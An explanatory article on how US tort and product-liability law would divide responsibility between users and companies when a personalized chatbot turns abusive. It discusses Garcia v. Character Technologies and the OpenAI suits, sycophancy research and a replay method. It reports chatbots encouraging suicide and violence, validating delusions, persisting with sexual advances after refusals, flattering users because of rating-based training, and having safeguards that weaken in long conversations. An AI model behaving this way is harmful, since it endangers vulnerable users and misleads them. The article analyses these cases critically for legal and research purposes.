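# Who is responsible when a personalized chatbot turns abusive: user conduct and design defect

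## Personalized chatbots, abusive behavior and the law of defective products

A personalized chatbot is a conversational AI system whose replies change with a user's messages, settings, ratings or stored history. It may produce insults, sexual harassment or encouragement of self-harm, often partly because of the user's own requests. If the user sues, a court has to decide how much of the harm came from the way the company built the chatbot and how much came from the user's conduct. In the United States, this question falls under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, and mostly under product liability, the part of tort law that covers injuries from defective products.

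### How personalization works

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that developers train on a large amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The model is usually the same for every customer, but the input differs. Each time a user sends a message, the app combines it with the company's standing instructions, a description of the persona (the character the chatbot plays), saved notes about the user, and the recent conversation. The user never sees much of this added text. The model continues the combined text, and that continuation becomes the reply. Companies call the saved notes memory, and when it is on, a user's remark can affect replies months later.

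Ratings change a chatbot's behavior more slowly. A company can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks to train later versions of the model or to adjust replies in a single account. Both uses make the kinds of replies that users like more common. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

A companion app is a product that offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or character for continuing conversation. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* defines a "companion chatbot" as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and can meet a person's social needs, in part by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. The definition excludes bots that only handle customer service. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*,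 California's definition is slightly broader than New York's because New York's also refers to a chatbot's ability to retain user history and send unsolicited prompts.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion even more broadly, as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The paper notes that people already turn to general assistants such as ChatGPT for social and therapeutic support. This definition matters in court because many of the pending lawsuits concern ChatGPT rather than a companion app. It also affects how many people count as users. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

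### What counts as abusive

Abusive behavior here means chatbot output that demeans, sexually harasses, coerces or isolates a person, or encourages harm to that person or others. Output that fits this definition is abusive even if the user asked for it, as when a user requests a cruel character and receives demeaning messages. The request is relevant to who should be held responsible for those messages.

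Coercion and isolation are harder to spot than plain insults because they can look like affection. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, reproduces messages from the court's opinion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who used the app Character.AI. In one message, a character modeled on a television heroine asked the boy to "stay faithful to me" and to turn away the romantic interest of other women. Other families' suits against the same company alleged that its chatbots manipulated and isolated children and exposed them to sexual content and violence, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey that an app vendor published but that draws on court dockets and attorneys general's websites.

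A recurring allegation in the suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is that the chatbot encouraged self-harm. In one suit, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

The person harmed can be someone other than the chatbot's user. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT validated her son's paranoid delusions about her before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty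 to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

An unpleasant conversation may not amount to harm. Knox and colleagues define harm as being worse off overall than in either of two imagined worlds, one without the AI companion and one in which its makers had designed it more responsibly. They offer hypotheses about what causes such harm but do not test them. Still, the comparison with the second world is close to the one a court makes when it asks whether a company could have built its product differently.

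### Who may share responsibility

A defendant will blame the user first. Users choose settings, write prompts, rate replies and sometimes work around safeguards. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of a teenager who died, OpenAI has raised the user's misuse as a defense.

The app company comes next. It picks the model, writes the standing instructions, decides what to keep in memory and sets the rules for stopping a conversation. California's companion chatbot statute places its duties on "operators", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025).

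Many app companies license a model from a supplier instead of training their own. The supplier is like a firm that sells engines to a carmaker. The judge in *Garcia* accepted a version of this comparison at an early stage of the case, letting a product claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component.

A chatbot's persona can come from the company, the user, or a stranger who publishes a character for others to talk to. The stranger may have written the line that made the character jealous or cruel, but is likely to be hard to find and unlikely to have much money.

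When the user is a child, the parents are often the ones suing, and the company may respond that they should have supervised the child better. The facts can weaken that defense. In *Garcia*, the parents had confiscated their son's phone, but he got around the restriction.

The length of this list matters because one of the parties may be unable to pay. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Moen records. Investors had once valued it at a billion dollars, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Under joint and several liability, which some states apply in some cases, an injured person can collect the whole award from any one liable party. Where the rule applies, a solvent model supplier may have to pay a bankrupt app company's share.

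### Negligence, strict liability and defects

An injured person can usually argue both negligence and strict liability. Negligence concerns the company's conduct, so the injured person must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this failure caused the injury. A chatbot company that skipped safety testing to meet a launch date would face a negligence argument.

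Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, and the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. California's Supreme Court established the rule in 1963 in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a power tool, and other states followed. Its usual modern statement is the products liability volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, published in 1998. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so its text does not bind a court until that court adopts it, and states differ on how much of it they follow.

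The Restatement, as reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million, and it counts even if the maker took all possible care. A design defect is a danger built into every copy by choices the maker could reasonably have made differently. To prove one under the Restatement, the claimant points to a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. A warning defect is a missing instruction or warning that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

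Design is the main issue in defect claims over chatbots. According to the National Law Review, the coordinated California suits against OpenAI challenge what the plaintiffs call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" and its lack of safety features. Because no two users see the same conversation, the company can argue, as a power tool maker cannot, that the danger existed in only one account and that the account's owner put it there. The claimant will answer that every copy has the same mechanism for turning a user's requests into harsher replies. That answer is strong if many users would make similar requests, and weaker if the user did something that hardly anyone else would do.

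Strict liability for designs is also less strict than its name suggests, because asking whether a maker could reasonably have chosen another design comes close to asking whether the maker was careless. It still helps claimants somewhat, because they can focus on the product and do not have to prove what the company's staff knew or should have done. Plaintiffs therefore tend to plead both strict liability and negligence, as the families in the California cases have done, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

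Being injured while using a product is little evidence that the product was defective. Open Casebook gives the example of Thomas Jenner, whose car crashed into a bicycle shop; nothing suggests that the car was working improperly. In general, the claimant must show that the defect, the injury and the causal link between them are each more likely than not. The company must prove its defenses, including any fault on the user's part. Under one of California's tests for design defects, however, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

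Comparative fault is the most important defense when the person suing is a user who helped shape the abuse. It reduces an injured person's damages by that person's own percentage of fault. A cyclist who loses $100,000 in a crash and bears 20% of the fault collects $80,000. Many states bar recovery once the claimant's share reaches or passes half. The rule works differently for a victim who never used the chatbot, such as Suzanne Adams. Her son's conduct would count as another person's wrongdoing, not as her own fault.

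### The steps of an allocation

A court, or an investigator preparing a case for one, can work through the problem in this order:

1. Trace the abusive replies to the user's messages, the persona, the memory and the underlying model.
2. Settle whether product liability law applies to the chatbot at all.
3. Test the design for a defect.
4. Judge whether the user misused the product, and whether the company should have expected that misuse.
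5. Decide what caused the injury, and whether some later act was so unforeseeable that it replaces the company's wrong as the legal cause.
6. Divide the damages among the people and companies at fault.

A claimant who loses at the second step can still pursue a negligence claim. According to Focal News, OpenAI has argued in the California cases that product liability law does not cover ChatGPT because it is a service, but service providers also owe a duty of care.

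Much of the dispute is over where the user's conduct belongs in this order. The same four months of provocative messages could be evidence that the design was sound and the user abused it, that the user rather than the company caused the injury, or merely that the user should bear some percentage of the loss. Either of the first two findings can leave the claimant with nothing, while the third only reduces the award. Companies will therefore raise the user's conduct early, and claimants will try to keep it out until the damages stage.

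State governments can often avoid much of this because a consumer-protection suit does not usually depend on one person's injury. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

A federal judge let most of the claims in *Garcia* go forward in May 2025, but the case ended in a settlement. As of 25 October 2026, according to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the question of liability as open on 1 December. By then, a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI.

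### An invented case

Because there are so few rulings, an invented case is the easiest way to see how the steps fit together. A 19-year-old signs up for a companion app and sets the companion to be a "possessive partner". Over four months, with memory switched on, the user asks for harsher and harsher scenes and gives the harsh replies high ratings. Then the user steps outside the role play and says they are depressed. The chatbot keeps demeaning them and says nobody else wants them, and the user ends up in the hospital.

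The losses total $1,000,000, of which $400,000 is economic loss (medical bills and missed earnings) and $600,000 is non-economic loss (pain and distress). The app company licenses the underlying model from a supplier.

The facts support arguments on both sides. The user asked for cruelty, kept asking and rewarded it. At 19, the user is an adult, so rules that protect minors do not help and the parents have no duty to supervise. But the user also said plainly that the situation had changed, and the replies stayed the same. The app company controlled the persona settings, the memory and whatever was supposed to happen when a user reported depression. The supplier never dealt with the user, and its share of responsibility depends largely on how the model would have answered the message about the changed situation without the app company's additions.

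## Tracing abusive behavior to the user and to the design

An investigator has to separate the causes of a model's replies to find out how it would have answered without the app company's additions. The main causes are the text of the current conversation, stored memory, the persona, training on user ratings, and safeguards that weaken as a conversation gets longer. These often act together. For example, a user asks for cruelty, the app saves the request as a preference, and by the third month the model continues after a message that would have made it stop on the first day.

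### The current conversation

Because a language model continues the text it receives, the conversation so far strongly affects the next reply. If the last forty messages are a scene in which one character insults another, a plausible forty-first message is another insult. Companies train their models to break the pattern in some situations, such as when a user mentions suicide, but that training has to outweigh the influence of the earlier messages.

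Sycophancy can turn this into a loop. The user says something, the chatbot agrees, the user becomes surer and says it more strongly, and the chatbot agrees again. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this loop with an imaginary user who reasons perfectly. The user starts with 50% confidence in a true claim, such as that a vaccine is safe. In each round, the user states an opinion drawn at random in proportion to their current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly, while a sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to make the evidence up.

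The user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Because the user takes the reports to be honest, each one shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 (three-fifths divided by two-fifths), either toward the truth or away from it. If reports against the truth outnumber reports for it by twelve, a user who started at even odds becomes more than 99% confident in a falsehood, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Hardly any users reached that point with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly, and the paper cites an estimate that 50% to 70% of replies from leading models are sycophantic.

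A comparison chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, produced fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot, so agreeing with the user causes some of the spirals. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true statements reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy also reduced spirals without eliminating them.

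The simulations involved no real people, and a belief about one yes-or-no fact is very different from an abusive relationship. Still, even a flawless reasoner in the simulation keeps restating the belief that causes the harm. A company will point to the same repetition in a user's chat log, but repetition alone is poor evidence that the user was careless.

Real conversations give more direct evidence about the model's role. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals while using chatbots. It gave these histories to current models and compared the new replies with the originals on 16 kinds of behavior. Because the user's words stay the same, any difference between the old and new replies must come from the model, its instructions or chance. The current models still showed behaviors characteristic of delusional spirals.

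The user chooses the messages, while the company chooses how readily the model follows a pattern, how much of the earlier text it sees, and which signals should override the pattern. An investigator should compare the harshness of each reply in the log with what the user had just asked for. Replies that are harsher than the user requested, or that stay harsh after the user stops asking, are evidence against the design.

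### Stored memory

When the app saves a request made inside a story as a note, the note can leave out the fictional context. "Asked for a cruel scene on Tuesday" may become "likes harsh treatment," and the model then receives that note in a conversation unrelated to the story.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but added that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. It gave no numbers. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI after a suicide attempt. His complaint, which Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center prepared, goes further, alleging that OpenAI stored what he wrote and built a psychiatric profile from it to keep him using ChatGPT. To settle that allegation, a court would need the company's stored data on the account, not just the chat transcript.

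Memory can also make a chatbot safer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries," short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT uses only when a serious risk arises. In internal tests spanning several conversations, OpenAI's updates raised the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% rise could mean that safe responses went from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Still, an app that can store a user's preference for cruelty could presumably also store the user's report of depression.

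The user decides whether to leave memory on and, where the app allows it, which notes to delete, while the company decides what the app saves, how it is worded, and when the model sees it. An ordinary transcript shows none of this, so an investigator needs the saved notes with their dates and, ideally, the complete text the app sent to the model for each reply. A harsh message at the start of a fresh conversation, before the user has asked for anything, is a strong sign that memory or the persona caused it.

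### Personas and relationship settings

A few sentences in a persona description can affect months of conversation, and they often have more than one author. A user may pick two words from a menu that stand for whole paragraphs written by the company. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot to write a text expressing its personality, then pasted the result into many later chats and kept revising it.

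A setting can also fail to do what the user chose it for. The evidence comes from Replika, a companion app that Luka launched in 2017. For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 reviews of the app from the US Google Play store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. Removing very short, very long and positive reviews left 35,105. They then used a language model to find complaints of sexual harassment and checked the results by hand, which left 800 reviews.

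Reviewers described persistent sexual behavior in 177 of the 800 reviews (22%), often after they had objected. Another 11% described safety measures that did not work. These reviewers had downvoted messages, told the chatbot to stop or chosen a nonromantic relationship, but the advances continued. One had picked the "brother" setting to prevent them. Some who had paid for the "romantic partner" setting also complained that the chatbot was more aggressive than they had wanted. In a few role-play complaints, the chatbot kept sexualizing users after they had said they were minors.

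Two other groups of complaints are especially hard to blame on users. Seventy-nine reviewers said the sexual behavior began very early, in one case by the seventh message, when a user has had little chance to influence the chatbot's behavior. Ninety-three said the chatbot started romantic or sexual exchanges and then offered to continue them for money. Luka chose what to put behind the paywall and when to advertise it.

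These complaints are unverified and come from people who chose to write them. The researchers did not see the conversations, and some reviewers may have left out what they themselves had typed. An investigator can still compare the user's setting with the chatbot's replies. If a user chose "brother" and received sexual messages, that choice is evidence for the claimant. If the user chose "possessive partner" and received possessive messages, the company will say that the product did what the user asked. The investigator then needs the full persona text, and a record of who wrote each version, to determine how much of that behavior the user requested.

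### Training on user ratings

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known early case of a chatbot that turned abusive in contact with the public. Microsoft released it on social media in 2016 as a friendly conversational bot and soon shut it down because it was posting racist and offensive remarks. Namvarpour and colleagues attribute the behavior to malicious users who manipulated the bot, while Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, cite it as an example of how toxic online text affects AI models. Both explanations can be true, because users supplied the abuse and Microsoft had built a system that would repeat it.

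Companies increasingly let users influence a model through ratings. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system assigns each one a score, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The company decides what goes into the score and how much each part counts.

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score used to train GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time. It finished releasing the updated model on 25 April. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling it back on 28 April. The company said the new data and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

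Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility." In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had already conceded that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

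OpenAI released several changes at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It is better evidence about who controlled the outcome, because people who pressed the thumbs-up button did not know how much weight OpenAI would give it, and approving one reply is hardly asking for a more flattering model. A thumbs-up also records only a user's immediate wishes, and Knox and colleagues compare serving those wishes to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit smoking.

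Replika's history allows a rough comparison between changes made by its developer, Luka, and users' complaints. From about August 2021, the app ran on an in-house model that Luka had adjusted using user feedback. In September 2022, Luka let Replika's avatars send selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars, and complaints of sexual harassment surged. They peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December, when Luka added erotic selfies from male avatars. Early in 2023, after Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italian users' data, Luka restricted erotic role play and the complaints fell significantly. This timing doesn't prove that the updates caused the harassment, since a new feature can attract users who want different things. But thousands of people are unlikely to have become more provocative in the same month by coincidence, so when behavior changes across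 many accounts just after an update, the update is the first cause to consider.

Another theory among some Replika users was that other people's abuse had taught the chatbot to be abusive. If the company trains on everyone's conversations, a user can receive abuse because of what strangers typed. That user's own log would not explain the behavior, so an investigator would need the company's training records.

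One user's ratings hardly affect a model trained on millions of ratings, but they can matter a great deal if the app uses them to adjust replies within that user's account. An investigator should therefore get the dated history of the user's ratings and the company's record of how it used them. A long run of thumbs-down ratings with no change in the replies would help a claimant. High ratings for cruel replies, as in the invented case, help the company, but less if the user gave them during plainly fictional scenes.

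### Long conversations

Safeguards can also fail because a conversation is long. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. In the company's example, a user's first mention of suicidal intent gets the right response, a referral to a hotline, but much later in the same conversation ChatGPT might give an answer that its safeguards should have blocked. This is probably because the pattern of the conversation comes to outweigh the company's instructions in the text that the model is continuing. That same month, OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare.

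Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in all. They defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a language model to label every message. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, it often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm.

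Romance may be linked to longer conversations because it keeps people talking or because the safeguards weaken as they talk, and the logs are not enough to tell which. All 19 participants joined the study because of harm, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary users encounter the same behavior. An experiment by Geng and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation. After ten rounds of discussion, models gave substantially different answers to questions such as a moral dilemma and used software tools differently.

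Later versions of ChatGPT handle long conversations better. The 2026 post from OpenAI reports 50% more safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 16% more in those about harm to others, again without starting rates. A company that has made such progress will find it harder to argue that the weakening was unavoidable, though the date of the injury matters because an improvement from 2026 is weaker evidence of what was feasible in 2024.

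The user decides to keep talking, but the company decides how long a session can run, how much of its beginning remains in the model's input, and whether a separate check screens each new message. An investigator can look for this kind of failure in a log by comparing replies to similar messages from different dates. If the chatbot answered a mention of depression with concern in the first week and an insult in the fourth month, the investigator then needs to rule out a model update or a new memory note as the cause.

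### Who started it and who escalated it

Zhang and colleagues classify harmful exchanges by the chatbot's role in them. They collected 35,390 conversation excerpts and accompanying posts that 10,149 Replika users shared on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They coded 2,000 by hand and used a language model to code the rest. About 29% contained harmful behavior by the chatbot. Of these, 34% involved harassment or violence, 26% relational transgression (the study's term for disregard, control, manipulation or infidelity), 9% verbal abuse or hate, and 7% substance abuse or self-harm.

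The study then distinguishes four roles according to who began the harmful behavior and how directly the AI took part.

| Role of the AI | Who begins | What the AI does | Suggested basis for responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | The AI | Carries out the harmful behavior, for example by insulting the user | The developer and company answer for the behavior itself |
| Instigator | The AI | Suggests harmful behavior or makes it seem normal | Design choices that prompted the suggestion |
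| Facilitator | The user | Takes part or gives help | The company's failure to provide adequate safeguards |
| Enabler | The user | Encourages the behavior, makes light of it or lets it pass | The company's failure to provide adequate safeguards |

All four roles lead back to the company, which is not very surprising because the researchers studied the chatbot's behavior and did not examine abuse by users. They also did not count how often each role occurred. The screenshots they used are limited evidence because users chose which ones to post and each holds only a few messages. A request two hundred messages earlier may have prompted an insult that looks unprovoked. Some users were deliberately testing the chatbot, for instance by giving it imaginary weapons.

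In other excerpts, the chatbot clearly escalates. In one role play, a user wrote only that their character fell to the ground, and Replika answered with extreme violence. The user had started the scene, but nothing in that message called for violence.

The roles can also change within a conversation. According to the complaint Tech Justice Law prepared, Michael Lines was the first to write that he believed he was "the son of man." He also wrote that he worried about being "in a crazy delusion," and ChatGPT answered that he might be describing a "divine calling." Later he told it that American Express had recorded his phone call. ChatGPT first explained that financial institutions routinely record calls, then asked whether institutions were reacting to "something divine within you." If these quotations are accurate and complete, Lines introduced the belief and doubted it, while ChatGPT countered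 his doubt and gave him a new reason to believe. But Lines's lawyers selected the quotations, so a court would want to see the surrounding messages.

### A procedure for one case

An investigator can test these explanations in four steps:

1. Secure the full log, including deleted and regenerated replies, with the memory notes, persona text, settings, ratings, standing instructions and exact model version.
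2. For each harmful theme, find the message that introduced it and the messages that made it more severe, and record who wrote them.
3. Replay the conversation up to the harmful reply while changing one thing at a time. Switch memory off, replace the user's provocative turns with neutral ones, or use another model.
4. Run each version many times and compare how often the harmful reply appears.

A claimant's lawyer should demand preservation of the records immediately, before arguing about what they mean, because some of the evidence does not last. For example, OpenAI keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time, and a company may replace a model without telling users.

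For the second step, at least two people should mark the log separately, without knowing which side is paying for the work. Researchers commonly measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Moore and colleagues report 0.61 among their human coders and 0.57 between the humans and the language model. They regard this as good agreement, but careful readers still differ on many messages. Each side in a lawsuit will dispute those messages, so the coders should write down their definitions before they start.

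Investigators have to start by replaying the conversation unchanged. If this hardly ever reproduces the harmful reply, either the reply was a rare accident or they are missing part of the input, and the other comparisons will be hard to interpret. Replacing the user's messages with neutral ones takes the most care. If the chatbot's old insults stay in the history, the model still has an abusive conversation to continue, so investigators have to let it answer each neutral message afresh and build new memory notes from the result. The neutral messages should also be roughly the same length as the originals and on the same subject, or the test will change several things at once.

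Substituting another model is easier because the history can stay the same. *DelusionEval* does this on a larger scale. The substitute also roughly represents the more responsibly designed companion in Knox and colleagues' definition of harm, provided that it was available when the injury happened.

### Replaying the invented case

In the first part of the invented case's log, the 19-year-old asked for the cruelty and rewarded it, which counts against the user and makes the chatbot a facilitator in Zhang and colleagues' terms. Once the user steps outside the role play and reports depression, the user is no longer asking for cruelty, and the demeaning replies fit the perpetrator role better. The chatbot's claim that nobody else wants the user needs to be traced separately. If the user had written that line into an earlier scene, the chatbot was repeating it at a terrible moment. If it first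 appears after the report of depression, the chatbot introduced it.

Suppose the investigators now regenerate the reply to the message about depression 200 times under each of five conditions. Two people judge whether each reply demeans the user, without knowing which condition produced it. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Demeaning replies out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything unchanged | 124 | 62% |
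| Memory off | 88 | 44% |
| Neutral turns instead of requests for harsher scenes | 12 | 6% |
| Another model, everything else unchanged | 18 | 9% |
| Standing instructions, persona and memory removed | 30 | 15% |

The app company will cite the 6% as evidence that, without the requests for harsher scenes, its chatbot would very rarely have demeaned a user who reported depression. The user will cite the 9% as evidence that another model given the same requests would usually have responded to the change. Both are right, because the reply became likely only when this model received these requests.

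Memory made a smaller difference. Switching it off lowered the rate by 18 percentage points. With 200 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for that drop is about 8 to 28 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. With the same rates and only 20 runs per condition, the interval would be about −12 to 48 points, and the company could fairly say that memory might have had no effect.

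The model demeaned a depressed person in 30 of 200 runs (15%) when it received the conversation without anything the app company had added. This is the most important figure for the model supplier. The app company's additions roughly quadrupled the risk, so the supplier can argue that most of the danger came from the app, but it would still have to explain why its model demeaned the person without them.

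A jury could not simply turn these rates into shares of fault. Using neutral turns removes 56 of the 62 percentage points and using another model removes 53, for a total of 109. The reductions overlap like this whenever a harm needs two causes, because removing either one prevents most of it.

### Limits of a replay

Language models generate words partly at random, so the same input can produce a kind reply and then a cruel one. Replaying the conversation can help estimate how likely the harmful reply was, but it cannot explain why that reply appeared on a particular night. A low rate does not make the danger trivial. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pointing out that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

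The version of the model that produced the abuse may no longer be available. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, all under the same name. The sycophantic version was in general use for only a few days, and during that time OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night. Someone harmed that weekend would need the exact version and instructions in force when the harm occurred, and only OpenAI could supply them. If it has not kept them, experts can test a similar version, but the other side will say that they tested a different product.

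Logs are also often incomplete. Users delete conversations, and families may have only screenshots. Moore and colleagues excluded some logs because they were image files or otherwise hard to parse. When a court receives a complete log, a judge may seal it to protect medical or sexual details. The parties' experts can still use a sealed log, but outside researchers cannot check the replay.

Replaying the conversation with another model is also difficult because the log contains only the messages that the user wrote in response to the original chatbot. If the other model had answered the first cruel request with concern, the user might have apologized, argued or moved to a different app. Replaying a single reply avoids most of this problem, but replaying four months requires inventing the user's side of the conversation. Even a perfect replay would explain only the chatbot's words, and whether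 those words put the user in the hospital would have to be established separately.

Finally, a user's input can be necessary for the harm without being blameworthy. When a chatbot answers a report of depression with an insult, the insult depends on the report, but the user did nothing wrong by making it. The requests for harsher scenes are harder to judge. They raised the risk roughly tenfold in the invented replay, but the app allowed a possessive persona, and the user may have seen the requests as fiction. Whether they count as misuse depends largely on what the company should have expected its users to do.

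## Deciding whether product liability applies to what a chatbot says

A chatbot company will usually try to end a product claim before anyone studies the chat logs. It files a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to rule that the claimant would lose even if the complaint's factual allegations were true. The company can argue that a chatbot is a service, not a product, or that the claim is really about the ideas in the chatbot's messages. It can also argue that the messages are protected by the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, or by Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for content that someone else supplied.

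The main ruling is the 2025 *Order* of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which Judge Anne Conway considered all of these arguments except Section 230. It was the only substantive ruling among the death and injury cases that Moen tracked through October 2026.

### What Garcia alleged

Conway had to take Megan Garcia's allegations as true, and no one proved them at trial. According to the complaint, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text." The two engineers left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal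 that gave Google a license to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

Until that month, the app was rated for ages 12 and up. Its characters imitated people by saying things like "Uhm" and displaying the dots that suggest someone is typing, and they often insisted that they were real people. Users could create their own characters by entering a name, a description and a definition, but Garcia alleged that these characters still relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

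Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. He also used personas for himself, which affected how the characters treated him, though Conway noted that it was uncertain how much. Within a few months he had withdrawn from his family and quit the basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told the character that he could come home to her right then. The character urged him to, and he died that day.

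### Product or service

Strict liability covers only products, so Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Florida follows an older version of the Restatement, which doesn't define a product but gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The 1998 version defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Neither version settles how to treat an app, so judges have to reason from the purpose of strict liability and from other courts' decisions.

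Those decisions conflict. Conway discussed the first four cases in the table below. The fifth came later. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes it and argues that California should treat the features of social media platforms as products.

| Case | Software | Product or service? |
|---|---|---|
| *Brookes v. Lyft* (Florida trial court, 2022) | A ride-hailing app that allegedly distracted a driver | Product, because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not the ideas in it |
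| *Jacobs v. Meta* (California trial court, 2023) | Facebook | Closer to a service, but the judge did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products |
| Social media addiction cases (federal court in California, 2023) | Several social media platforms | Defects in particular functions could support a product claim |
| *T.V. v. Grindr* (federal court in Florida, 2024) | A dating app | A recommendation favored the product claim, but the case ended before the court adopted it |
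| *K.G.M. v. Meta* (California trial court, 2026) | Meta's and YouTube's platforms | The court would not extend product liability to them |

Whether product liability applies depends largely on whether a judge looks at the whole platform or at one of its functions. A judge may see a platform that connects people as a service but still treat its missing age check as a product defect, like a missing guard on a saw.

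Conway recognized that part of Garcia's complaint was about content, including the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. But Garcia also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway wrote that the "harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects." She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from those defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

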